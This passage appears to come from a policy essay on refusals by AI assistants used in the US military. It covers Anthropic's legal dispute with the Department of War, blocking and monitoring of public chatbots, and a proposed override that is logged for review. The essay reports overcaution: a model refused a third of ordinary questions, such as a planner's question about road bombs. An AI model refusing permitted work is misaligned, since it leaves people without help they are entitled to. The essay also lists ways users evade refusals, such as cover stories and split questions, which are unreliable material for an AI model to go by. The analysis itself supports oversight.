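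Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the evidence before the court included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. This may be the episode at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that Anthropic resolved with its partners and the government. If so, the court in Washington treated the episode as support for the department's fears, while the court in California treated it as a problem the parties had solved.

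On 27 August, the California court had set aside a separate designation of Anthropic, made under another law. It called that designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions, because the law in that case defines supply-chain risk more narrowly. The D.C. Circuit found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulating AI.

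The designation under the 2018 act therefore remains in force. It keeps Claude out of the department's systems and contractors' work for the department, but ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes that it doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. How broadly it applies to contractors is less clear. Steptoe wrote in October that the department still hadn't posted the formal order it needs to apply the exclusion broadly, while National Law Review advised contractors to treat the restrictions as binding anyway.

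On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to a rehearing because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small sample for a forecast.

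Anthropic's two prohibitions, on autonomous weapons and surveillance of Americans, don't cover the planner's question, which is about keeping a patrol away from bombs. A provider could keep both prohibitions and still train its model to answer her. The public version of Claude 4.5 Sonnet refused a third of the veterans' questions in EdgeRunner's test. If those questions were as ordinary as the veterans intended, most of the refusals can't have been about either prohibited use. The dispute is mainly over who may set limits, and settling it for either side would not by itself fix mistaken refusals.

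Leaving the limits to the provider preserves correct refusals, at least for people who don't try hard to get past them, but it doesn't prevent any of the workarounds. The planner can still lie, split her question, use her phone or download an open-weight model.

### Who should decide what a military model refuses

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that "minimal refusal" probably meant a model with few safeguards or none. She was also worried that private companies were making decisions about warfare that should be a state's responsibility, including which guardrails constrain a state's use of force.

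The first concern counts against removing refusals, and the second against letting companies choose them. The two concerns are compatible if a state sets the limits, takes responsibility for them and has them built into the model. The department could argue that "all lawful uses" already does this, since the state, not a supplier, makes the law.

But even if it is lawful to ask a model for the signs of a bomb, it may be unwise to rely on the answer if nobody has tested the model on such questions. An official in a hurry may also misjudge what is lawful, and a model that refuses almost nothing won't make anyone stop and check. A written list of what a military model should refuse, kept in its baseline, would be more useful than a general permission or a company's private judgement. Even if parts of the list were secret, outsiders could at least ask who had approved it.

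### Forbidding, blocking and monitoring

Some workarounds do harm whether or not the refusal was a mistake. The planner's assistant should have answered her, but she still exposes her patrol's route if she puts it into a public chatbot. Blocking such tools on the network works from the first day and stops even people who have never read the rules. When the Army cut off NIPRGPT, the official responsible thought that guidance alone would have failed.

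Research on office workers suggests how staff might respond. *Learning from "Shadow Security"* (Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, 2014) analysed 118 interviews about security rules at a large multinational company. It found that some employees who cared about security but thought they couldn't follow the official policy devised their own precautions, usually without the knowledge of security staff or senior managers. The researchers called this shadow security. They thought these precautions might be less safe in theory than the official rules, but were the best compromise staff could find between doing the job and managing the risks they understood.

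A planner who removes the date, the route and the unit's name before asking a public chatbot is doing something similar. Under a ban, she breaks the same rule as a colleague who pastes in the whole order. If the network blocks the chatbot, she may use her phone, where only her own precautions protect the information.

Kirlappos and colleagues recommend that organisations learn from such practices instead of trying to eliminate them. Their interviews came from one company, years before ChatGPT, and people tend to describe their own rule-breaking favourably. The study also doesn't show how many people give up when a rule gets in their way.

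Blocking can help even if it doesn't stop everyone. Suppose 100 people would take a refused question to a public chatbot on a work computer, and a block makes 70 of them give up while 30 use their phones. Exposure falls by 70%, which may justify the block. But the security team could see all 100 cases before and can see none of the remaining 30, so it may believe the problem has gone. To find out, it would have to ask people, who will answer honestly only if they don't expect punishment.

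Blocks and inspections can stop personnel from using a public chatbot on official networks or an unapproved model on an official laptop, but they don't affect what the planner types into an approved assistant. Monitoring might catch her, for instance by searching prompts for stories that many users repeat, though it will also flag staff who really are writing fiction for exercises.

Punishing everyone who gets past a refusal also seems unwise. A force could punish people who enter false information or upload forbidden data, but promise not to punish those who report a refusal and what they did about it. This promise would sometimes protect people who admit to giving the AI a cover story, but officials would learn which refusals lead people to lie.

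### Supplying approved tools that meet the need

The Inspector General's reviews of messaging apps support this response. Some personnel had broken the rules because they lacked suitable equipment, and the office recommended, among other things, supplying it. People have less reason to go outside official channels when those channels give them what they need.

For AI, this could mean approving a second model that answers what the first refuses. The department expanded GenAI.mil in August to offer more choice, which may also have helped some users in this way. But ChatGPT Mil may refuse the same requests if it behaves like OpenAI's public models. Each extra model also needs its own tests.

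Choosing a tool should start with the refused tasks rather than the products on the market. The planner needs a reliable list of signs that a bomb is buried in a road. A searchable copy of the relevant manual might serve her better than any chatbot, with no refusals. So might a duty engineer who answers the phone at night. Cyber defenders probably do need a model, because they want help with malware that no manual describes.

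Suitable tools would reduce the use of public chatbots and private laptops, even among people no assistant had refused. They would not attract someone who uses a private account to keep an exchange out of official records, as some subordinates at the Defense Digital Service believed their colleagues were doing. If the new tool also refuses the planner's question, she can again pretend it is for a novel.

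### A recorded override

Many hospitals limit which patients' files each doctor or nurse can open. In an emergency, a doctor can often open a file outside those limits by giving a reason, and the system records the access for later review. Hospitals allow this because they can't foresee every patient a doctor will have to treat, and a delay could kill someone. They accept some improper access in return for speed, and rely on the review to discourage misuse.

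An assistant could work similarly. After a refusal, the planner would press a button, choose a category such as route safety, and explain in a sentence why she needs the answer. The log would keep the refusal, her reason, the answer and the model version together. If the official responsible for the platform had decided in advance who may do this and for which kinds of request, each use would be an authorised exception.

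The button couldn't switch off a trained refusal, so the platform would have to send the question to another approved model that answers such requests, or to the same model with a system prompt explaining the exception. Either would be a separate configuration, with its own tests and its own entry in the baseline.

The main worry is that the override becomes a habit. In *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems Based on Audit Trails from Access Logs* (2006), Røstad and Edsberg examined the access logs of a hospital's electronic patient records. They concluded that staff used the override too often and too widely for it to count as an exception. The log was so large, and the stated reasons so uninformative, that nobody could feasibly check it for misuse. The reasons nurses gave in the barcode study were often just as unhelpful.

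Frequent overrides can be legitimate. A doctor who opens a file through the emergency route every day may have a good reason each time, because the normal rules don't fit her job. The two hospital studies show that overrides can become routine, but not what share of them are improper. A hospital can't work out that share either if its log is too large and vague to audit.

The same could happen on GenAI.mil. If its users received 5,000 refusals a day and overrode half of them, reading all 2,500 entries at five minutes each would take about 208 hours, or a full working day for 26 reviewers. Reading a random 5% would take a little over ten hours. Someone who misused the override once would then have only a 5% chance of being discovered, assuming the reviewer recognised the misuse. For someone who did it 20 times, there would be a 64% chance that a reviewer read at least one case. Sampling is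 therefore a reasonable defence against habitual misuse but a poor one against a single serious request. The platform would have to exclude the most dangerous subjects from the override, or require a second person's approval for them.

Frequent overrides can also be a sign that a refusal is unnecessary. If 400 planners override the same refusal in a month and reviewers find nothing wrong, the official in charge can have it removed, which leaves fewer overrides to read. This works only if someone is assigned to do it. In the hospital that Røstad and Edsberg studied, widespread use of exceptions suggested that the ordinary access rules needed improving.

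A planner would have less cause to lie in the reason box than in the chat, though it would be just as easy. She could get the answer by giving her true reason, and if she lied, she would be lying to her own organisation and not just to a chatbot. A reviewer who knew that she plans routes would also notice if she claimed to be writing a novel.

Most of the known exceptions made by defence organisations and providers are broader than this. The Pentagon's exception for messaging apps covers the use of an outside tool, and Anthropic's looser terms for national-security work applied to a whole class of customers. Neither requires individuals to explain why they need an answer that a model has refused, and the public accounts of GenAI.mil describe no such feature.

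An override would remove most of the reason for using cover stories and secret prompts or taking an urgent question to a phone. It would not attract people who want a faster tool or don't want their names on a request. The rules on classified data would still apply, and an override would not make an unlawful request acceptable.

Recording exceptions would also help fill the gap in the test evidence, because the log would pair answers the assistant normally withholds with the honest questions that prompted them. If an engineer graded a few hundred of these answers, the force would learn how often the assistant's lists of bomb signs leave something out, and could warn planners before they rely on one.
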